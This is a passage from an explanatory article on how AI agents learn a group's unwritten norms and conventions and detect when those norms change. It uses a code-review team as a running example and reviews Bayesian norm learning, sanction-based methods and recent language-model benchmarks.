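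The convention gap might nevertheless help an agent detect a change, though neither paper on the gap tests this. When partners follow the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card, 0.8 per cent of the level-5 agents' immediate plays fail. If a partner dropped the rule and its hints conveyed only their literal content, about 41 per cent would fail, making a failure 51 times as likely after the change as before it. An agent that initially put the chance of a change at 1 per cent would raise it to 34 per cent after one failure and 96 per cent after two in a row, but by then it would have lost two of the team's three lives.

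An agent would have to track each situation separately, because the overall gap might stay the same if partners replaced one informative convention with another and everyone learned it. The agent would also have to compare similar stages of the game, because the gap varies even when conventions don't change. For level-5 agents, it is about +7 points in the opening turns and +37 in the middle of the game. A change-point detector that didn't account for this could flag the normal variation as a new convention.

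Outside Hanabi, an agent would rarely have an exact baseline. For example, nobody can calculate from a handbook how often a four-line fix with one approval can be expected to break the program. The agent would have to estimate that rate from past faults, which are rare and may be discovered months after the team has changed its practice.

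## How can an agent tell a new norm from a habit or a breach?

An agent may notice that its colleagues now merge small changes with one approval, and even predict when they will, without knowing whether the team permits it. The same merges could come from a new norm, a few people's habits or breaches that nobody has mentioned. Methods for learning norms therefore use three kinds of evidence besides how common a behaviour is: people follow a rule even when it puts them at a disadvantage, they sanction those who break it, or they stop sanctioning a breach they used to sanction.

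Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, describe a case that would mislead an agent that watched only the behaviour itself. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching might skip smoking the feathers, taking it for a useless habit. But the others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Their response is good evidence that the usual way of making arrows is a norm.

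### Compliance at a cost

Agents can infer some norms from how others behave, without seeing a sanction. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested this in a Markov game, a simulation whose state changes as several agents act, each for its own rewards. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles, such as farmer or cleaner.

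A learner in this game assumes everyone else follows the same set of norms most of the time while pursuing their own interests. It doesn't know which norms these are, so it starts with 68 candidates (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). A prohibition rules out actions with a certain effect, such as stepping onto somebody else's land where there is an apple. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

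For each candidate rule *ν*, the learner works out how another agent would plan if the rule held. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is then

P(*a* | *s*, *ν*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the reward the other agent can expect from that action onwards, less the cost of breaking the rule. The learner compares this with the probability of the same action without the rule and updates its belief by Bayes's rule.

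A simplified case with the study's own settings shows the effect. An apple is worth 1, and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. An agent beside an apple on somebody else's land can take it or walk on for a payoff of 0. If no rule forbids taking it, the agent takes the apple with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73 per cent, and walks on 27 per cent of the time. If a rule forbids it, the gain and the penalty cancel, and the agent walks on half the time. Seeing the agent walk on therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.50/0.27, or 1.86. The learner starts each rule at a probability of 5 per cent and adopts it at 95 per cent, so it would need ten such observations.

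Restraint is stronger evidence of a norm when the temptation is greater. If the apple were worth 3, walking past it would multiply the odds by 2.5. If the apple were worth 1 and avoiding that spot were worth 3 to the agent for its own reasons, walking past would multiply the odds by only 1.08.

In the code-review team, an author waiting for a second approval an hour before a deadline is good evidence that the old rule still stands, and much better evidence than an author waiting on a quiet afternoon. Similar evidence for the new practice is harder to find, because merging after one approval saves time whether or not the team allows it, and nobody has to give anything up to use a permission. Compliance that goes against an author's own wishes could reveal a new norm only if the team had started to expect people not to request second reviews for small changes, and a nervous author who wanted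 one went without.

### What newcomers learn, and what they miss

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan first had one learner watch three experienced agents that followed five norms. It picked up most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. By the end, the learner had found 83 per cent of the norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real, which works out to roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

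The learner inferred some of the false rules because certain situations never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The learner updates each candidate rule separately to avoid checking every possible combination, so evidence for one rule doesn't count against a similar one that would explain the same behaviour.

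The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it. After 300 steps, the learner gave this duty an average probability of only 40 per cent, and it often concluded that the duty didn't exist when it was merely hard to fulfil. An agent could make the same mistake in the code-review team during the holidays, if authors go without a second review because they can't find a reviewer and the agent concludes that they don't need one.

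A group can lose a norm in a similar way. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and each one that died was replaced by a newcomer who didn't know the norms. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. This was partly because newcomers had few agents in their own role to learn from. Agents also resampled the rules they followed from their beliefs every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through. Others then saw less evidence of it, and the whole group forgot the obligations even though no agent had decided to drop them.

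Shared norms can also form among learners who start with none. Three such learners tried out rules they thought might apply, watched each other do so, and came to agree on some of them without any sanctions. Many of these rules were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

Assuming that everyone shares the same norms makes learning fast, but the assumption fits poorly when a team is partway through changing its norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner pools all its evidence, so it could mistake one hurried engineer's habit for the team's practice. The norms in the newcomer experiment also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test how the learner handles a change.

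### Objections as evidence

Earlier work by Savarimuthu and colleagues relied on sanctions. An onlooker can recognise an angry gesture as disapproval without knowing its cause, then compare the situations that provoke such gestures to find what they have in common. This is harder when people object to something that didn't happen, such as a missing second approval. The agent then has to compare merges that drew an objection with similar ones that didn't, and work out what was absent. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust.

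When nearly everyone complies, an agent can learn little from sanctions alone, so *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines them with evidence from compliance. The method uses three probabilities: that somebody sees a breach (*p*obs), that somebody who sees it sanctions it (*p*sanc), and that a punishment occurs for an unrelated reason (*p*pun).

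| After the behaviour in question | Somebody objects | Nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| The norm is in force | *p*pun + (1 − *p*pun) × *p*obs × *p*sanc | (1 − *p*pun) × (1 − *p*obs × *p*sanc) |
| There is no such norm | *p*pun | 1 − *p*pun |

Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the effect on the odds that the norm is in force. When nobody objects, the agent multiplies those odds by

1 − *p*obs × *p*sanc.

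Cranefield and colleagues set *p*obs and *p*sanc to 0.99 and *p*pun to 0.01 in their experiments, so one sanction multiplies the odds by about 98, and one unpunished breach divides them by about 50.

They tested the method on agents that moved around a network of 35 points under several norms. After 20 observations in which 30 per cent of behaviour ignored the norms, their agent chose plans that complied with the real norms 67 per cent of the time. The sanction-based method reached 5 per cent, and a method that assumes people mostly comply reached zero. The comparison may favour the new method because the test norms were written in its format.

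In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn what their group punishes and then punish the same things. An agent can "zap" others nearby, and every agent receives a record of each zap and each unused chance to zap. Each agent trains a classifier network on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent receives a bonus for zapping when the predicted probability of disapproval is at least 50 per cent, and a penalty, usually twice as large, when it is lower.

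In one game, berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour, but the agents prefer different colours. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more. They zapped about as often as other groups, so the gain came from what they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did worse than those with the public record, but better than agents with no classifier.

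This method counts every unused chance to punish as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare it to driving, where other drivers would count as approving of how you drive whenever they could honk at you and don't. Counting silence this way could badly mislead an agent in an office. Suppose the two-approval rule is fully in force but colleagues object to only 9 per cent of breaches. A classifier trained on their reactions would learn to predict disapproval with a probability of about 9 per cent, which the 50 per cent threshold would convert to approval. The agent should instead compare the objection rate for breaches with the rate for merges that have two approvals. If those merges almost never draw an objection, 9 per cent is a clear sign of a rule.

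### How much does one silent merge count?

Cranefield and colleagues' formula can be used to weigh silence in the code-review team. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the two-approval rule still stands, or odds of 9 to 1. An author then merges a small change with one approval, and nobody objects. The calculation covers only the silence, not what the agent could learn about the author from the merge. The numbers are illustrative, except for Cranefield and colleagues' settings in the last row.

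| Silent breach | Chance that somebody notices | Chance of an objection, if noticed | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the old rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary merge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 89% |
| Ten ordinary merges | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 78% |
| One merge in front of the person who wrote the rule | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 68% |
| One merge, with the settings from the experiments | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 15% |

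One ordinary silence hardly matters, but silence from the rule's author, who was watching and would normally speak up, counts for as much as 15 ordinary ones. The answer depends heavily on the two probabilities. If the author hates confrontation and would object only 20 per cent of the time, the same merge leaves an 88 per cent chance that the old rule still holds.

The row for ten merges assumes that each silence is independent, which is often wrong. The agent may not know whether anyone in this team ever objects to anything. Suppose there is an even chance that colleagues object to 60 per cent of the breaches they notice, and an even chance that they never object at all. One silent merge still multiplies the odds by 0.91. But for *n* silent merges, the multiplier is

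0.5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6)ⁿ + 0.5,

which never falls below one half. Ten silent merges leave the old rule at 84 per cent, and even a thousand leave it at 82 per cent. Past a certain point, more silence mostly tells the agent that this is a team whose members keep quiet.

Silence is much stronger evidence that a norm has changed if people used to object. Suppose that in spring, colleagues objected to six out of ten single-approval merges. If the same people are still reading the merges and the old rule still holds, each such merge has a 0.4 probability of drawing no objection. Three silent merges in a row lower the probability that the old rule still holds from 90 to 37 per cent, and ten lower it to about 0.1 per cent. The agent should check who made the earlier objections, because they may have come from one strict colleague who has since left or moved to another project.

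A single objection can outweigh many breaches that nobody objects to. If a breach has a 9 per cent chance of drawing an objection and an unrelated complaint has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, one objection multiplies the odds that the old rule still holds by about 10. It would take about 24 breaches without an objection to cancel that. The agent also has to check what the objection was about, since a colleague who complains about a merge may be annoyed by the bug in it rather than the missing approval.

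### Trivial rules as a test of enforcement

An agent can find out whether a quiet team would object to anything by looking at how colleagues treat rules that have little practical effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though it may mean a great deal to the group, as with the Awá rule about feathers. They argue that such rules let members see, easily and often, whether people still enforce rules at all.

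In their model, a group has 100 members, some of whom always punish violations while the rest never do. When two members meet, one is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule only if the bystander isn't a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so members benefit from staying in the group only if more than half of it are punishers. They learn that share from the bystanders they meet. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses but learns just as much about the share of punishers.

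Suppose a group adds meetings governed by silly rules to its important ones, until the silly ones make up 90 per cent of the total. By the time a member has had ten important meetings, it has seen about 100 bystanders instead of ten. If 60 per cent of members are punishers, the standard error of the member's estimate of that share falls from 15 percentage points to 5, which makes it much easier to tell 60 per cent from 50.

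Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups whose members had become very unsure what share of the group would punish rule-breaking. When 60 per cent still punished, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules shrank more. When the share of punishers had dropped to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Silly rules had these benefits only when showing oneself to be a punisher was a small burden. In groups whose members already knew the share, silly rules only added to the burden.

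The code-review team might have a rule that the title of every change starts with a verb. If colleagues still correct titles but say nothing about a missing second approval, they are evidently reading the merges and willing to object, so their silence is stronger evidence that they accept the missing approval. If they have stopped correcting titles too, the team may just be busy, and the agent can conclude little about the approval rule.

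This inference is weaker in an office than in the model, where a member who punishes one violation punishes them all. People may correct a title because it takes five seconds and offends nobody, but avoid the more awkward conversation about a skipped review. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that *metanorms*, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, also vary substantially across societies. The study examines whether people who watch others punish some violations can work out how to respond to new ones. An agent has to do something similar, because how often people objected in its last team may be a poor guide to how often they will in its present one.

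Silly rules may also help by giving agents practice with norms. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, simulated agents that foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped because the harm came too late for agents to connect it with what they had eaten. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, with better results in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* likewise found that apparently pointless rules can help a group learn to enforce and comply with norms in general. Both results concern how agents learn to enforce norms, and neither tests whether an onlooker can use a trivial rule to judge the state of an important one.

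### Why nobody objected

Colleagues may say nothing because they accept the new practice, haven't noticed it, find objecting too much trouble, or are afraid to object. In the formula, inattention lowers *p*obs, while the effort of objecting and fear lower *p*sanc. All three make silence weaker evidence of acceptance, and the agent can look for signs of each.

Inattention is the easiest explanation to check. A colleague who corrected a spelling mistake in the same change opened it and probably saw how many approvals it had. A colleague who was on leave that week has not accepted anything. An automatic notification in a busy channel shows only that people could have noticed.

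Whether objecting is worth the trouble depends on the stakes and on how people can object. Few engineers will start an argument over a renamed variable, so silence about trivial merges doesn't show that the team would accept one approval for a 40-line change. The agent should give more weight to silence when objecting would have been easy, such as when a colleague was asked directly how reviews were going and raised only other complaints.

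How afraid colleagues are to object depends on who broke the rule. Suppose that, if the rule stands, they would object to 40 per cent of breaches by the newest member but only 2 per cent of those by the head of the team. If the agent again starts out 90 per cent confident that the old rule stands, ten merges by the head without objection lower that confidence to 88 per cent, while one by the newest member lowers it to 84. The head's merges may do more to change what people expect, but the silence that follows them is poor evidence that anyone agrees. For the same reason, when the rule's author sees a merge and says nothing, that silence is informative only if the author feels free to object to the person who made it.

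What colleagues tell a newcomer, or how they answer a request for a second review, is better evidence of a new norm than silence, because silence can more easily result from inattention or fear. Colleagues can still be wrong about what the others privately think.

### When should a norm expire?

An agent that never drops a norm can perpetuate one that people have abandoned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that this may happen with robots that learn from old examples, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago. One remedy is to periodically infer norms again using only recent events, and to drop any norm that those events no longer support.

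A norm can also go unenforced because everyone follows it. If everybody gets two approvals, nobody has any reason to object, and a program that deletes norms after three months without a sanction would delete this one. Vinitsky and colleagues had a related problem when they let the classifier keep learning throughout. The group's earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because once agents had stopped doing what the group punished, the classifier received no more examples of it and no longer recognized it as forbidden. The researchers solved this by ending the classifier's training after a fixed time. That preserves the old norm, but an agent with a frozen classifier can't learn that the group has changed it.

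Cranefield and colleagues' formula avoids this kind of forgetting. When nobody breaks the rule, a lack of objections is equally likely whether or not the norm exists, so it doesn't change the odds that the norm exists. Only a breach that nobody objects to lowers them. An agent should therefore record how often people had a breach to object to, as well as how often they objected.

The formula does not allow for change, but an agent can add a hazard rate, the probability that the rule changes at each merge. Suppose the agent starts out certain that the old rule stands and sets this rate at 0.02. It comes to favour the new rule after four breaches without an objection in a team that used to object to 60 per cent of them, but only after 19 in a team that objected to 9 per cent. By the 19th, the hazard rate alone would have raised the probability of the new rule from zero to 27 per cent, so much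 of the agent's conclusion would rest on its own assumption about how often rules change.

That assumption can differ between rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that important rules tend to vary only for a reason, while silly ones can vary for any reason or none. The agent could therefore use a higher hazard rate for the wording of titles than for reviews of the payment code. It could also look for a cause, such as better automatic tests, before concluding that the team has relaxed an important rule.

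A norm can also weaken gradually. In the simulations of *Punish and Voice*, an agent's tendency to follow a norm depends partly on the norm's salience, which rises or falls with the behaviour the agent observes. For a team partway between two rules, a similar measure might work better than a single expiry date. An AI agent could then treat the two-approval rule as weakened for spelling corrections while still expecting colleagues to insist on it for anything that affects customers' money.

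## How well do current language models pick up a group's unwritten rules?

Researchers have tested most methods for learning norms on small, purpose-built programs, but many of the agents now used in teams are language models. Their training text covers norms in general but not a particular team's. Four studies from 2026 tested whether such models can learn rules or shorthand that nobody explains to them. The norms in these tests stay fixed, so the results show how well a model learns an existing norm and are only indirect evidence of whether it would detect a new one.

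### Hidden norms in a group chat

Some groups of friends answer bad news with a practical next step and find sympathy out of place. An AI assistant that offers sympathy there has missed how the group talks. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests for this with 38 invented group chats. Each chat has about 27 messages. Other members follow a hidden norm in two or three of these messages, and the rest are ordinary talk. The model then writes one reply to the last message.

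The chats cover 22 norms, such as answering a yes-or-no question with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, and naming a concrete risk before agreeing to a plan. During construction, the researchers gave a Gemini model the same final messages without the demonstrations and discarded any chat where the model's reply already followed the norm, so ordinary good manners aren't enough to pass.

Each of eight models answered every chat three times and passed if at least two replies complied.

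| Model | Plain prompt | Told that a norm might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

The plain prompt asked only for the next message, while the other prompt added that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm. With that hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18 of the 24 chats it had failed with the plain prompt and still passed the other 14. A vaguer instruction to use the chat to understand the group's tone and local habits made no difference on average (32.2 per cent).

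The two strongest models could evidently find the norm in most chats, but with the plain prompt they often didn't act on it. In a separate trial, Winiarek and colleagues explicitly told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate them, and scores could come close to the maximum. Copying a pattern is therefore easier for the models than deciding, without being told, that what others did earlier should govern their own replies.

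The agent in the code-review team might benefit from an instruction that the team may have unwritten rules. However, the test can't show whether this instruction would also lead the agent to infer rules that don't exist. Every chat in the test contains a norm, so a model that treated any repeated pattern as binding would score well. In a real team, the same model might mistake three hurried merges for a rule.

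The scores are imprecise because they come from only 38 chats, and the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's gain runs from 32 to 63 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 85 of them, and accepted more replies than Gemini did (38 against 29). Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge left the main pattern unchanged.

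*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models learn from being corrected. Because a single reply can't show this, it uses longer chats in which scripted members give the model chances to break a hidden norm and react when it does. Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted significantly more than the open-weight models.

### Learning from penalties

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 50 norms that are too arbitrary for a model to know in advance. Six to ten agents run errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving, on a grid laid out as a café, a bank or another public place. All the agents are subject to the same hidden norm, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag.

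An agent can break the norm, but it then loses 20 points and is marked with a red X for one step. It earns 10 points for each of its two goals, so one breach cancels the reward for both. At least one background agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations being penalised.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down and revising its guess at the norm. It then enters new episodes with its final guess, which it can no longer change. In these episodes, the shortest route always breaks the norm by design. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

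| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open-weight models | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands themselves were easy, since Claude Opus 5 reached 96 per cent of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was given the norm, so it had more trouble finding the norm than following it. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and the table counts only the best result for each norm. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve these tasks, but not how well a typical person does.

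The stronger models' statements became more accurate over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. They learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it dropped the rule only after being penalised itself.

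Penalties in NormGym are automatic, so a single unpunished move should have refuted that belief. The set-up may explain part of the failure, because the model's memory held only the last ten steps in full, plus a few steps with penalties, and the prompt's wording drew attention to the model's own penalties. People who played the game said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

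This weakness matters a great deal for tacit change. When a team relaxes a rule, a member who still follows the old one does nothing wrong, so the agent in the code-review team could keep requesting two approvals for months without anybody correcting it. Its colleagues' merges would be the main sign of the change, and these models make little use of such evidence.

The models' final statements also included rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each statement into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43 per cent were invented and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. In one case it described the required queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. An invented rule lowers the score only if it keeps the newcomer from its goals or causes it to break a real one, so a model can score well despite inventing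 many rules.

### Copying the habits along with the norm

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much a newcomer copies a group. The newcomer, a small language model called Gemma-3 4B, debates difficult exam questions with two stronger models. The stronger models follow a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, starting with "Great question!" or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and participates more over the course of 50 questions.

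A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Its instructions were to re-establish dialogue if the others stopped engaging, and did not mention norms. Models given a plain prompt in LoSoNA also scored low.

The researchers then added a "normative module", in which another model edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They compared four designs:

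- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match transcripts of the others' debates.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the norm it sees in those transcripts, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met a refusal.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each member seems to believe and expect.

All four helped, but unevenly. Modules using Gemma 4 31B followed the norm in 69 per cent of messages on average, compared with about 35 per cent for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Norms requiring a small insertion, such as an emoji, were the easiest, at 61 per cent, while those requiring a word an exact number of times reached only 17 per cent. Small differences in wording could matter more than the logic of the rule. When the norm required messages to begin with an invented word, Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit complied 62 per cent of the time for "gramblix" but less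 than 2 per cent for "zorbax".

In the next experiment, individual group members also had habits that nobody enforced. Copying these habits along with the required behaviour is called over-imitation. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one group, the norm was to include a lightning bolt in messages, while some members also used a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". A Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed all four and made up a purpose for each.

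Copying a habit can be sensible if the agent isn't sure whether the group requires it. Suppose the agent estimates a probability *p* that a star is required, access to the others' reasoning has value *v*, and adding the star takes effort *c*. Including the star is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than *p* × *v*. Adding a star takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that it is required would justify including it.

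Wynn and colleagues therefore made the habits take up space the newcomer needed for the task. They limited its messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the other members habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly all versions, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective newcomer would have skipped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback, as Keupp and colleagues found in 2016.

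Some engineers on the code-review team merge after a single approval, and one of them might also skip the automatic tests. An agent that over-imitates could copy both practices, although the team has accepted only the first.

### Why NormGym's distractor test points the other way

Li and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the background agents an extra behaviour that carried no penalty. Depending on the norm, the agents either all left by the same door or all paused after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm itself. Its score dropped on the other two, which each forbade one door. In one of those cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

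The two tests measure different things. In NormGym, a newcomer that copied the pauses would arrive later but could still succeed. When the others all used one door, the newcomer had an assigned exit, so it had little reason to follow them. Wynn and colleagues count every copied habit as over-imitation, even a harmless one. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores therefore show that it picked up the norm despite the distraction, but they are weaker evidence about whether it copied anything else.

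Feedback was also much clearer in the grid world, where a red X marks one agent's move at one moment. "No response." rejects a whole message without indicating what was wrong with it, so the newcomer has to compare many messages to find out. When colleagues go quiet after a merge, their feedback is more like "No response." than a red X.

The models and norms also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the normative modules, and the researchers chose norms it had already mastered. The result might not hold for the many norms it had trouble finding.

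The design of some modules also encouraged copying. Direct Edit is instructed to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which nearly amounts to an instruction to copy the habits too. Infer + Edit learns from transcripts of members following the norm, without refused messages for comparison. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules use the group's responses, and some evidence suggests they copied less. But they still copied, so the instructions can't fully explain the copying.

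Over-imitation should have been easier to avoid in the debates because each habit belonged to an individual member, while everyone followed the norm. A newcomer could have ruled out the habits by tracking who did what, just as sorting merges by author would expose one engineer's habit in the code-review team. With only two other members, however, it had little to compare.

### Shorthand between people and models

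A newcomer also has to learn a group's shorthand, which is a convention rather than a norm. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten tangrams to each other over 50 turns, swapping roles each turn. Each tangram came up once in each of five blocks, and after every turn both partners saw the target and the listener's choice. The pairs were two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each. Nobody told the human players what kind of partner they had.

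| Pair | Accuracy in block 1 | Later accuracy | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% in block 5 | 20 at first, 6 at the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 86% in block 2, 99% in block 4 | 58 at first, 56 at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% in block 5 | about 30 at the end |

People with human partners mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly described shapes and their positions, and only 5 per cent of the messages between its copies relied on comparison alone. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. Speakers repeated more of an earlier description if it had worked, except that GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing so when its listener was a person.

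In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt that told it to use comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those between two people. Accuracy was somewhat higher than with the default prompt but still well below that of human pairs, and the partners didn't reliably reuse more of each other's words.

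The prompt did change what people believed about their partner. With the default prompt, 12 per cent took GPT-5 for a human, and 59 per cent did with the humanlike one. A team might likewise assume that an agent that writes as tersely as everyone else also understands the team's terse messages.

Two copies of a model may use the same wording without having worked it out together. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared the wording of real pairs of AI agents with made-up pairs who had never played together. The overlap was nearly complete in both, with no statistically significant difference. Human partners used more similar words than strangers did, and this difference grew over time. GPT-5's copies in the tangram game still learned something, since their accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent. Perhaps each copy would have described a figure in much the same way to anyone, and the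 pair only had to learn which figure the description meant.

Jones and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which pairs of AI agents, with one partner giving all the descriptions, got worse over time. So even success between copies of a model depends on the task. If several copies of one model work on the code-review team, their agreement about what a thumbs-up means is weak evidence of what their human colleagues mean by it.

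### What training can improve

Models learn to use shorthand well when trained to do so. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often describe something at length and later refer to it briefly. They trained models to prefer the long version for first mentions, so that the models wouldn't use shorthand before anybody shared it, and the brief version for later ones. The models also produced a special marker before each repeated mention, which helped them tell the two cases apart.

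The test was a word game in which the speaker describes everyday objects without naming them. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma 2 shortened its messages from 42 to 31 characters, and the trained Llama 3.1 shortened its messages from 48 to 42. Without the training, messages often grew longer. Human speakers shortened theirs to 17 characters. The training barely affected the models' general abilities.

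Hua and colleagues found that prompts and examples didn't work well for getting the models of the time to pick up a group's conventions. GPT-5 did shorten its descriptions when the humanlike prompt told it to, so prompting can now make a model briefer, but it may still not work well for making the descriptions understood.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models to develop shorthand without examples of people doing so. The models played picture games with each other, and the speaker produced four descriptions at each turn. Training favoured the shortest description that the listener understood over longer or failed ones. When the trained speaker played with human listeners, its messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter over the game, while success rose by 16 per cent. For tangrams, messages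 became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent.

Training for both success and brevity was necessary. A model trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer over the game, while one trained only for brevity left a simulated listener close to guessing.

These methods teach a model to create shorthand that a listener can follow. In the games with people, the trained model always spoke and the person always listened, so the results don't show whether it would adopt a shorthand that its colleagues already use.

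Training has so far helped less with learning norms. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose most, from zero to 13.7 per cent, when they trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's action broke the norm. The trained model still hardly ever revised its beliefs in response to what other agents did. A larger model might improve more.

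### The missing test: a norm that changes

No published benchmark appears to change a group's norm partway through. Li and colleagues say their test leaves out changing norms, and Winiarek and colleagues leave adaptation over several turns to future work. The group in *Reading the Room* keeps the same norm throughout, although the paper stresses that real norms can shift quickly.

The closest existing tests don't involve a group. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure mental flexibility, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave language models a 64-round version in which the rule changed without notice after eight correct answers in a row. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive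 Abilities* (2026) used up to eight rules in succession and scored models on how many guesses they needed for each. Another test is the *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026).

Card sorting is much easier than keeping up with a team's unwritten rules. The feedback is immediate and always correct, so one wrong answer shows that the rule has changed. The whole rule also changes at once, whereas colleagues may adopt a new practice one at a time without mentioning it.

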